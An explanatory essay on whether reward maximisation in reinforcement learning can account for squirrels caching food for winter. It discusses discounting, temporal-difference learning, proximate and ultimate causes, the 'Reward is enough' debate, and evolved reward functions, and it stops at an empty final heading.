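# Can Reward Maximisation Produce Planning for Future Scarcity? Evolved Rewards, Immediate Rewards and Foresight

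## What reward, value, fitness and planning mean

Many animals prepare for scarcity while food is still plentiful. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn, bears fatten before hibernation, and farmers fill granaries. Biologists call hiding food for later recovery caching, or hoarding. According to one influential theory in psychology, neuroscience and computer science, animals learn to act in whatever way brings them the most reward. Preparation for winter seems hard to explain with that theory, because the animal does the work in October but needs the food in January.

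A squirrel holding an acorn could eat it, but buries it instead. Hunger does not explain the burial. *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, a review by Seed, Clayton and colleagues of how animals choose, notes that squirrels full of acorns go on foraging and hoard the excess. Something else must make the squirrel dig. It might foresee the winter, or it might have a habit, learned because burying brought a reward before. Burying might itself be rewarding, as eating is, or the shortening days might simply trigger the digging. The squirrel would look the same to an observer in each case. Most of the vocabulary for telling these cases apart comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error.

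### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning an agent, which may be an animal or a program, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a number and arrives in a new state. The number is the reward signal, and the agent's learning process works to increase it over time. The reward function is the rule that fixes which states or events produce how much of it. In a squirrel, the signal would have to come from the squirrel's own brain. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stress this because the usual diagram shows reward arriving from the outside world, which they consider seriously misleading for anyone interested in animals. Strictly, then, the acorn is only the occasion for a reward, and the reward is what happens in the nervous system when the squirrel bites into it. (Probably no brain contains one master signal of this kind. The single number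 stands in for many neural signals that together rate how well things are going.)

Primary rewards are inborn, and the taste of a nut is a plausible example. A secondary reward, or conditioned reinforcer, is a stimulus or event that has become rewarding because the individual learned that it predicts primary reward. If a squirrel regularly finds acorns under one particular oak, the sight of that oak can become rewarding to that squirrel, but not to squirrels that haven't learned the association.

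An agent that cared only about the next reward would often do badly, so the theory has it maximise a sum, the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step from now, $R_{t+2}$ is the reward after that, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and distant rewards count almost as much as near ones as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

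The length of a time step greatly affects how much weight a squirrel in October gives to a meal in January. If a step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a delay of a hundred days reduces the meal's weight to about 37 per cent of that of a meal today. If a step is a minute and $\gamma$ is still 0.99, the weight has more than six hundred zeros after the decimal point before the first non-zero digit. A squirrel that learned minute by minute would need a discount factor of about 0.999995 to give the January meal even half the weight of a meal today. This arithmetic gives some support to the suspicion that reward maximisation cannot explain hoarding.

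Value is the return an agent can expect from a given state or action, and it can easily differ from the immediate reward. Digging uses energy and perhaps exposes the squirrel to hawks, so its immediate reward might be low or negative, yet its value is high if enough food follows. An agent that chooses well goes by value, which is a prediction it has to estimate from experience.

That is difficult when a long chain of actions leads up to the reward, since it is unclear which of them deserves the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Agüera y Arcas, in *What Is Intelligence?*, recounts how Richard Sutton, then a graduate student in psychology, found a way round it in the 1980s by turning mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning into a learning algorithm. Sutton's method, temporal-difference learning, does not wait for the end of the chain. After each step the agent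 compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$V(S_t)$ is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, $V(S_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the state it has reached, and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose a squirrel sees an oak, climbs to a branch, and eats there for a reward of 1. All values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. On the first trip, the meal raises the value of the branch to 0.5. The value of seeing the oak stays at zero because the branch still had no value when the squirrel reached it. On the second trip, reaching the branch is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of seeing the oak rises to 0.225. Over many trips, the value of the branch approaches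 1 and the value of seeing the oak approaches 0.9. Value has spread backwards from the meal to the sight of the oak without the squirrel having to imagine a meal.

There is evidence that brains do something similar. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, while macaques learned that a light signalled juice. As Agüera y Arcas describes the results, the neurons at first fired above their background rate when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the extra firing came at the light and not at the juice. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing fell below the background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as that of a temporal-difference error, which is positive when an outcome is better than expected, zero when it is as expected and negative when it is worse. The match is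 not exact, as Agüera y Arcas points out that people readily learn board games that temporal-difference learning fails to master, and that newer experiments suggest dopamine carries other information as well.

Temporal-difference learning spreads value back along sequences of events the animal has lived through, usually many times. A squirrel in its first autumn has never seen a winter, so whatever makes it bury acorns, it cannot have learned from its own experience that buried acorns help squirrels survive one.

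### Three meanings of "reward"

People who argue about hoarding use the word "reward" for at least three things. The first is the signal a squirrel's brain generates at the moment of acting, such as when it pats soil over an acorn. The second is value, the expected total of such signals. The third is the benefit to fitness, which is an animal's expected contribution to later generations. A squirrel with food in the ground in January is more likely to be alive in spring and to raise young. Selection acts on fitness, but no animal senses it directly. The sentence "The squirrel's reward for burying nuts is that it survives the winter" is therefore about fitness, and it leaves open what goes on in the squirrel's head.

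The distinction matters because selection can connect the three. Suppose squirrels inherit differences in how rewarding they find burying food. Those that find it more rewarding bury more, eat better in January and leave more offspring, and after enough generations most squirrels find burying rewarding in autumn. This might be called an evolved reward for burying, part of an evolved reward function that each of them inherits. Singh and colleagues build a formal account of optimal reward functions on this idea. They describe evolved rewards as converting distal pressures on fitness into "proximal pressures on immediate behavior".

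An evolved reward is therefore immediate, even though the fitness benefit it stands for is delayed. Suppose a sated squirrel gets a reward of 0.1 for eating another acorn and 0.4 for burying it. Even with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward counts, it buries the acorn. The hundred-day delay in the arithmetic above doesn't affect its choice, because no reward in January has to influence what it does in October. Selection has already taken the delay into account, because the squirrel's rewards were shaped by which earlier squirrels survived until spring.

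An act like burying could be a primary reward if, as Singh and colleagues argue, primary rewards include more than food, water and sex. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that animals explore and play without first learning to link either activity with food or some other bodily need, which rules out secondary reward. Singh and colleagues think it more likely that exploration and play contributed to reproductive success often enough for evolution to make them rewarding in themselves. Burying might have become rewarding in the same way.

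The idea that squirrels find burying rewarding is still a hypothesis, and it is circular if the only evidence for it is that squirrels bury. It becomes testable if it also predicts other behaviour, for instance that a squirrel will learn a new action to get the chance to bury, as a rat learns to press a lever for food. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that natural selection produced the digging response directly, with no reward signal involved.

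### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Biologists could describe the gap between the squirrel's present motive and the winter benefit long before computer science offered terms for it. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers that he considered equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution. The days had shortened enough to make warblers ready to migrate. A cold air mass came through that day.

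Day length and cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, are proximate causes, which govern how an individual responds to its surroundings. The winter food shortage and the inherited disposition are ultimate causes, which have a history of many thousands of generations of selection. Mayr thought that a complete explanation needs both, and that many heated disputes in biology came from one side giving a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one. In his example, early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, makes its legs grow. Loeb's finding doesn't contradict the earlier explanation, because it gives a proximate cause and the earlier explanation gives an ultimate one.

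"It buries nuts because burying is rewarding" and "it buries nuts because winter is lean" are compatible explanations of a squirrel's behaviour. The reward signal is a proximate cause and the winter famine an ultimate one, so establishing either does not refute the other. The ultimate explanation also doesn't imply that the squirrel thinks about winter. Mayr allowed that an individual with the right inherited program acts purposively, in a purely mechanistic sense, but denied that natural selection has any purpose, so it is imprecise to say that evolution plans for the winter. Selection reflects winters that have already happened, and if the climate changed tomorrow, squirrels would go on burying nuts for a while.

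In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, divided the field's questions further, into four: what mechanism causes a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved and what it contributes to survival. Boise State University's *Tinbergen’s Four Questions* classes the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate. Adding development is useful here because it distinguishes a squirrel born with a taste for burying from one that acquired it.

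Even that contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because an inherited program can specify a result completely or specify only a capacity to learn. Mayr illustrated this with two birds. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species seeks out other cowbirds once it is independent, although it has never seen one. A gosling learns to follow the first moving thing it meets after hatching. Reinforcement learning is like the gosling's case, since the squirrel inherits its primary rewards and its way of learning, and learns the values from experience.

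### Four grades of future-directed behaviour

Proximate explanations of hoarding differ in how much of the future the animal must represent. The least demanding explanation is a fixed response to a cue. Short days and a spare nut trigger digging, regardless of how earlier digging turned out. This response needs no learning or reward signal, because natural selection can shape it directly.

A learned habit also requires associative learning, in which the animal links stimuli, actions and outcomes that occur together, without imagining anything. It repeats an action because that action has been rewarded in similar circumstances. An inborn reward for burying would work this way, with the reward coming immediately. The value an animal stores can depend on its state when it learned. In an experiment that Seed and colleagues describe, starlings learned about a blue key while hungry and a red key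 while partly sated. Blue brought food after 15 seconds and red after 10. The birds later preferred blue, even though the timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays. Food had been worth more to them when they were hungry, and they continued to value the blue key accordingly.

Model-based planning means choosing an action by using a learned model of the world to predict its consequences. Psychologists test for it by changing how much an animal values an outcome while the animal cannot perform the action that produced it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had been made nauseous pressed it less from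 the start, although no rat had ever been sick after pressing. The standard reading is that they combined the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. Adams later found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses, rather than 100, kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with nausea, because pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on planning.

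The most demanding grade of planning is foresight of a need the animal does not currently feel, which a model alone does not provide. A sated squirrel's model might correctly predict that burying an acorn now means having it in January. But if the squirrel values that acorn by its present appetite, the acorn is worth next to nothing and the squirrel has no reason to bury it. The squirrel would also have to predict its future hunger and value the acorn by that. In the standard associative models of choice, as Seed and colleagues explain, a change in hunger can alter what food is worth now, but a change that the animal merely anticipates cannot. The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not have this restriction, because hunger can be part of the state, and a planner whose model includes its own future hunger will act on it. Experiments are needed to show whether any animal's model includes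 its future hunger.

Behaviour does not always fit one grade. A lost honeybee that spots a known landmark can work out a route home that it has never flown, which a simple habit cannot explain. But Seed and colleagues doubt that the bee represents its own flying as what gets it home. A higher grade is also not necessarily better. Habits are quick and take little computation, and in a stable environment repeating what has worked may be safer than calculating again. An animal that survives the winter on a fixed response gains little from foresight, unless its winters vary in ways the response cannot handle.

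Whether reward maximisation can produce preparation for scarcity is therefore several questions, which differ in the sense of "reward" and the grade of behaviour involved.

| Version of the question | What "reward" refers to | Grade at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Can selection for reproductive success produce hoarding? | Reproductive benefit | Fixed response to a cue is enough |
| Can an animal that pursues immediate rewards stock up for winter? | The signal at the moment of acting | Learned habit |
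| Can learning to maximise total reward produce planning? | The expected total of signals | Model-based planning |
| Can an animal act now for a hunger it does not feel? | The expected total, rated by a future need | Foresight |

The hypothesis that reward is enough to produce intelligence in general bears mainly on planning and foresight. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that non-human animals cannot act for a future need they do not feel now, concerns only foresight. A squirrel with a thousand buried acorns is not a counterexample to it if an inborn reward or a fixed response explains the digging.

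## The argument that reward is enough to produce planning

The best-known argument that reward can explain intelligence in general also uses a squirrel as an example. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that the single aim of maximising reward could account for most or all of the abilities that researchers study in animals and machines. All four authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they included the Singh who had worked on evolved rewards and Sutton, who devised temporal-difference learning. Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues thought one goal might produce all the abilities, because the natural world is so complicated that an animal gets little reward unless it can perceive, remember and plan.

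### The squirrel argument

Their example amounts to this:

1. We can understand a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a cumulative reward such as satiation, which they also describe as negative hunger.
2. In the squirrel's environment, nothing keeps hunger low for long unless it can recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to cache them, remember the places and bluff potential thieves.
3. A squirrel that succeeds in maximising satiation therefore has these abilities.
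4. It has them because they serve satiation, so we need not suppose a separate goal for each.

The "planning" in this example is choosing where to cache food. Silver and colleagues assume that the squirrel caches, and don't explain why an animal trying to minimise hunger would bury food. Ben Dickson gives a reason in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), an article about the paper. He writes that a squirrel that can only find food will starve when food becomes scarce, so it also needs to store nuts and recover them in winter.

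Step 3 follows almost automatically from step 2. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that does well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If no agent can keep hunger low through the winter without a store of food, then any agent that does keep it low has a store. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which supports caching better than it supports planning. A squirrel that buries spare nuts whenever the days are short will be no hungrier in January than one that imagines the coming winter. To show that the squirrel needs foresight, we would have to show that simpler mechanisms fail in its environment, and the example includes no such argument.

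In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) left for future work the similar question of whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior". Two of them, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

*Reward is enough* contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This hypothesis does not explain how a reward maximiser comes to exist. They also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward would acquire these abilities in practice if its environment were rich enough.

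Silver and colleagues' main evidence for the conjecture is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack against defence, although nobody had rewarded either skill separately. They offer no guarantee about how much experience such learning takes, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which it fails.

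Winter may be an environment of that kind for a young squirrel. AlphaZero could lose a game and start another, but a squirrel that stores no food in its first autumn may not live to try again. Silver and colleagues expect learning to produce the abilities that an environment "repeatedly" demands, and a squirrel meets only one winter a year. Unless young squirrels copy older ones, the conjecture can't explain why they hoard food in their first autumn. The hypothesis might still explain it if something other than the squirrel's own learning supplied the ability.

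### Satiation, survival or reproduction

Silver and colleagues think a squirrel would also need to perceive, move and handle things if, instead of satiation, it maximised survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain. They also imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, store pebbles, persuade people to help and build a company. The choice of reward may matter little for learning to see or climb, but it matters more for storing food.

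Suppose first that the squirrel's reward is satiation. Storing food adds 0.1 units of hunger a day for 50 autumn days, and prevents 1 unit a day for the 100 days of winter. If all days count equally, storing adds 5 units of hunger and prevents 100. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, those totals are about 4 and 38, as valued on the first day of autumn, so storing is still worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are about 1 and 0.05, so a squirrel that maximises its discounted satiation stores nothing. Silver and colleagues allow the agent to maximise a finite sum, a discounted sum or an average per time step, so naming satiation as the reward doesn't settle whether a maximiser prepares for winter.

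Satiation and negative hunger also stop being equivalent once the squirrel can die. If negative hunger is scored between −1 and 0 each day, a squirrel facing a long hungry winter could improve its total by dying early, because death ends the negative scores. It would lose all its future reward by dying if it were instead scored on satiation, between 0 and 1.

A reward of 1 for every day alive avoids that problem, and with a long enough horizon it makes storing food worthwhile. But the squirrel would get the same reward every day whatever it did, until it died and could no longer learn. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI, lists "Don't die" among the aims that can't feasibly serve as a reward signal within a lifetime.

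If the reward is reproductive success, the learner is a population improving over many generations rather than an individual squirrel. Silver and colleagues describe evolution as maximising fitness by mutation and recombination, and call reproductive success "one possible reward signal" behind natural intelligence. Byrnes complains that they never clearly separate this from learning within a lifetime. He considers the claim trivial if "reward" means fitness, because evolution obviously did produce perception and language. He considers it mostly false of animals if "reward" means the signal that drives an individual's learning, because brains also rely on inborn circuits and on kinds of learning that reward doesn't drive. For hoarding, the fitness version is the usual ultimate explanation, and it doesn't settle whether the squirrel plans.

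### What Silver and colleagues concede

Silver and colleagues accept in *Reward is enough* that some knowledge has to be innate, which is a less extreme position than the title suggests. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They attribute such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines. A squirrel in its first autumn seems to be in a similar position, since it has to store food before it has experienced a winter.

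They also accept that reward is not the only signal a learner uses. Estimates of value provide "rich secondary signals", and some agents plan with learned models.

A footnote adds that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal, provided it serves that goal. The paper later applies this idea to people. Maximising fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how that brain develops into an adult's.

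This leaves room for an inborn reward for burying. Silver and colleagues point out that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour, but they make a much stronger claim, that abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly. A squirrel that buries nuts because burying is rewarding doesn't support the stronger claim, since its caching doesn't emerge from the pursuit of satiation. Selection has, in effect, rewarded the behaviour itself. The stronger claim could then hold only for selection, with fitness as the reward.

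### Is the argument circular?

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, thinks the hypothesis explains nothing. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he points out that Silver and colleagues treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and that they measure success by reward. Their claim that maximising reward produces intelligence then means that achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

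The objection is strong against the claim about intelligence in general, but weaker against the squirrel argument, because we can measure satiation and caching separately. If we fix the reward as satiation, choose a discount factor and describe the environment, we can work out whether a maximiser would store food. It would if winters were lean and it gave future satiation enough weight, but not if food were equally plentiful all year and storing took effort. Real squirrels could behave differently from this prediction, so the claim is testable unless the burying is the only evidence for the reward.

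### Can reward create anything new?

Roitblat also objects that reward only selects among behaviours that already occur. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. Psychologists who trained rats to press levers and pigeons to peck lit keys had unknowingly chosen actions that the animals were already inclined to perform. Pigeons in a dark box peck a lit key even without a reward. AlphaZero also started with the rules, the set of possible moves and a method for searching through them, all supplied by its designers.

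A reader's comment under the article replies that nobody claims brains start out blank, and that survival and reproduction shaped the mechanisms animals inherit. This is fair to Silver and colleagues, who allow for innate knowledge, but it relies heavily on evolution, which also needs variation to select from. A better reply is that learners can combine old actions in new ways. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves, for example, and it found its openings on its own.

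How much this helps depends on whether partial successes are rewarded. To discover caching unaided, a squirrel would have to carry a nut away, dig, drop the nut in, cover it, leave it alone and come back when food is short. If it did each of these by chance one time in ten, it would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. Until then, it would get no winter meal that could reinforce the digging. An inborn tendency to dig when holding a nut, or a small inborn reward for covering one, would greatly improve these odds. Roitblat's objection is therefore strong against the idea that squirrels discover hoarding by trial and error, but weak against the idea that they inherit part of it and refine the rest.

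### Does everything reduce to gain?

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, calls the hypothesis a *reductio ad lucrum*, a reduction of behaviour to gain. He sees it as a return to behaviourism and *Homo economicus*, the wealth-maximising person of economic models. His counterexamples are innovators, who can typically expect to gain little or even lose, and criminals, who would earn more over a lifetime in other work.

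These cases count against income as the reward, but not against reward in general, because a defender can always add excitement or a sense of calling to the reward. Glukhov anticipates this reply and argues that once the reward includes enough such extras, nobody can say what the person is maximising, or how the person would know. He is right, and the circularity problem then returns.

His case against fitness as the driver of natural intelligence is weaker. He notes that plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, but intelligence can increase fitness in some environments and not in others. He also notes that higher primates evolved to have single births instead of litters, but a mother who raises one infant well may leave more descendants than one who loses most of a litter.

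Glukhov's remarks on foresight bear more directly on the squirrel. Bees build a remarkably regular honeycomb by each following a simple built-in rule, whereas an architect first builds the structure in the mind. Glukhov reserves the word "intelligent" for agents that can use a representation of reality to compare futures, including futures unlike anything they have experienced. Some reinforcement learning agents do plan with learned models, as Silver and colleagues could answer. But a squirrel could maximise the same reward by following a built-in rule or by planning, so knowing the reward doesn't tell us which it does.

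### Would one reward signal do?

Byrnes asks the reader to design a bird that has to learn to sing and whose brain can already judge how good a song sounds. To learn which notes to sing, the bird should get more reward for better songs. But it also has to divide its time between practising and foraging, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. For that decision, practice should be more rewarding when the song is bad. A single reward signal can't meet both requirements. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improved very slowly would get almost nothing from practice, even though it ought to continue. Byrnes's solution, which he says evolution found, is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better songs, and the part that divides the bird's time gets more reward for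 practising when the songs are bad.

His other example is a man called Ned, whose entire brain learns to make bad events less likely. Ned wakes on a camping trip to find a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is sensibly less keen on camping, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to recognise a spider. A squirrel could have a similar problem. If reward trained its estimate of how much food it had buried, and a high estimate felt good, it would come to overestimate its stores and stop burying food too soon. Some parts of a brain therefore have to learn what is true, whether or not the truth is rewarding.

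Byrnes anticipates the reply that a brain with several signals and some purely predictive parts is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. Silver and colleagues might well say this, given the concessions about secondary signals and learned models. That reading preserves the hypothesis in a weaker form, because reward becomes the standard for judging the whole animal and is no longer the signal that trains every part of it.

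### Which goals can a single number express?

*Reward is enough* builds on Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing one such goal. Still, if no reward can express a goal, we can't explain an animal's behaviour in service of that goal as maximising a reward for it. A squirrel in autumn has to weigh several things, including present hunger, hawks and the size of its store.

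Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that animals need a list of rewards, one for each objective. They say that evolution may optimise only reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and sex separately. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting can miss good compromises. Suppose foraging in the open scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, hiding scores 0 and 10, and foraging near cover scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two options always scores 5 or more, while foraging near cover scores 4. The compromise therefore never has the highest weighted sum, even if a squirrel needs some food and some safety to stay alive.

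They also claim that pain and hunger can't share a signal, because pain needs a response at once while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, because if the reward depends on the animal's condition, an injury can count heavily straight away and hunger can count for more with every hour.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks are beyond any reward function of the standard kind, called Markov, which takes account of the present state and action but not of the history. One of their examples translates easily to squirrels. Suppose a squirrel passes an oak and then a hazel each day, and we want it to bury a nut at exactly one of them. Let $b_o$ and $n_o$ be the rewards for burying and not burying at the oak, and $b_h$ and $n_h$ the rewards at the hazel. The two acceptable routines should be equally good:

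$$b_o + n_h = n_o + b_h = m$$

The unacceptable routines are burying at both trees, which earns $b_o + b_h$, and burying at neither, which earns $n_o + n_h$. Together they earn $2m$, so they can't both earn less than $m$. Whatever rewards we choose, at least one unacceptable routine earns at least as much as the acceptable ones.

The problem disappears if the state includes a memory of what the squirrel did at the oak. Preparing for winter raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the benefit of burying another nut depends on how many are already in the ground. A reward that reflected this benefit would need some record of the store. Without one, the squirrel has to rely on a rough rule, such as that burying nuts is good in autumn.

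Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks in small artificial environments for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting they found some that no Markov reward could express. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. That could matter for an evolved reward function, which has to work in both mild and hard winters.

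Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles on histories. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from the decision theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
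- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: an agent that prefers acorns to beechnuts also prefers a gamble that might yield acorns to the same gamble with beechnuts in their place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee that a single number, its utility, can rate each whole history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, guarantees that this number breaks down into rewards for single steps:

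$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is one step of experience, $h$ is the history that follows it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. A suitable reward and discount factor exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. Placing the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse which one is preferred. The two-tree task breaks this rule because burying at the hazel is better or worse depending on the choice at the oak.

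Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a fixed limit, such as eating as much as possible while keeping the chance of starving below one per cent, can also violate the axioms of independence and continuity. A large penalty for starving might produce much the same behaviour, but the right size for the penalty would depend on the winter.

These results don't refute the squirrel argument, because satiation is easy to express as a reward. They count against the more general assumption that some reward signal must capture whatever an animal is trying to do. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) include that assumption among the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They want researchers to notice what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, not to abandon reward. Completeness, for instance, rules out values that an agent can't compare with each other, and some philosophers believe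 happiness and justice are such values.

### Maximising or getting by

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) questions whether evolution maximises anything. In their account, an organism has to meet only a minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, and a lineage can acquire flight, vision and hearing without any of them being an objective. Hamidi went further in a talk reported in Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)* (2026). He argued that grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, so neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. That would violate completeness, and no single reward could then capture what evolution is "for".

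This is a problem for the claim that evolution as a whole maximises a reward, but less of a problem for the argument about hoarding. Hamidi accepts that selection improves fitness within a niche, and squirrels that differ only in how much they bury compete in the same niche. The minimal criterion does weaken step 3 of the squirrel argument, though. A perfect maximiser must have every ability that would further reduce its hunger, but an animal that only has to survive until spring can do without many of them, possibly including foresight.

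In the session where Hamidi spoke, David Abel distinguished a learner's goal from the "breadcrumbs" that lead towards it. The two need not have the same form, so a single-number reward could guide an animal towards a goal that can't be expressed as a single number. A small reward for each nut it buries might lead a squirrel to store enough food for winter, but something must first make burying nuts rewarding. Hamidi complained that researchers asked where an animal's rewards come from tend to answer "evolution" without explaining how selection would produce them.

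## Natural selection as the designer of reward signals

Researchers use models to study how natural selection shapes reward signals, because nobody can watch the process over thousands of generations of squirrels. Computer scientists give simulated agents different inborn rewards and measure the fitness each agent achieves. Economists model natural selection as an employer deciding what to pay workers for.

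### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues turned the question of where rewards come from into a search problem with four parts:

- An agent $A$, with its own senses, memory and way of learning.
- A space of reward functions $\mathcal{R}_A$, containing every reward function the agent could be born with.
- A distribution of environments $P(E)$, which gives the chance of being born into each one.
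- A fitness function $F$, which takes the history of a whole life and returns a number, such as the number of young raised.

An agent is born into some environment $E$ with a reward function $r_A$, learns from its rewards, and leaves behind a history $h$. In a longer version of the work, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the optimal reward function as:

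$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

Read from right to left, the formula uses $F$ to score each history that the agent might produce, then averages the scores over all the histories that chance could produce in an environment, and then over all the environments. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average.

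The agent learns only from $r_A$, and $F$ doesn't depend on the agent's discount factor. If fitness is the amount of food eaten over a lifetime, a meal in January counts as much as a meal in October, however steeply the agent discounts the future.

The formula has two nested loops. In the inner loop, which lasts one life, the agent uses its rewards to learn how to behave. In the outer loop, which runs over many lives, reward functions that lead to higher fitness replace the others. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes natural evolution and learning in the same way.

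Singh and colleagues expected the two loops to capture different facts. A fact that holds in every environment can be built into the inherited reward function, but each agent has to learn whatever varies. For example, a squirrel's inherited reward function can reflect the fact that winter follows autumn, but the squirrel has to learn where the nearest oak is.

The space of reward functions always includes a fitness-based one, which rewards the agent only when its fitness goes up. If fitness is the number of young, this function might give 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The optimal function is chosen from the same space, so it can't do worse than the fitness-based one. It can do better if the agent is bounded, with limited memory, knowledge, computation or lookahead. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a sufficiently good learning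 method would need no reward except for fitness. But a squirrel rewarded only for births would have to survive a winter before it received any reward to learn from.

### Why thirst should be unpleasant

In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed between environments. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step and added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so the agent couldn't just stay beside the food.

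The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Q-learning is a kind of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state.

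The best function gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. (It gave 1.0 when the agent was thirsty but not hungry and 0.5 when it was neither, but agents were hungry almost all the time.) The 0.04 difference between the first two rewards is in effect a penalty for thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Some functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little.

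Without the penalty, an agent could eventually have learned the value of water, because drinking makes eating possible, and water would then have become a secondary reward. But this learning is slow. If the walk from water to food takes ten steps, and the agent has a 0.9 chance of remaining able to eat at each step, it arrives able to eat only about one time in three (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Many early trips would therefore end without a meal and teach the agent nothing good about water. With the penalty, even the first drink brings some relief. The reward function encoded the fact that thirst is bad, which held in every environment, and each agent learned where its own water was.

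### Opening empty boxes

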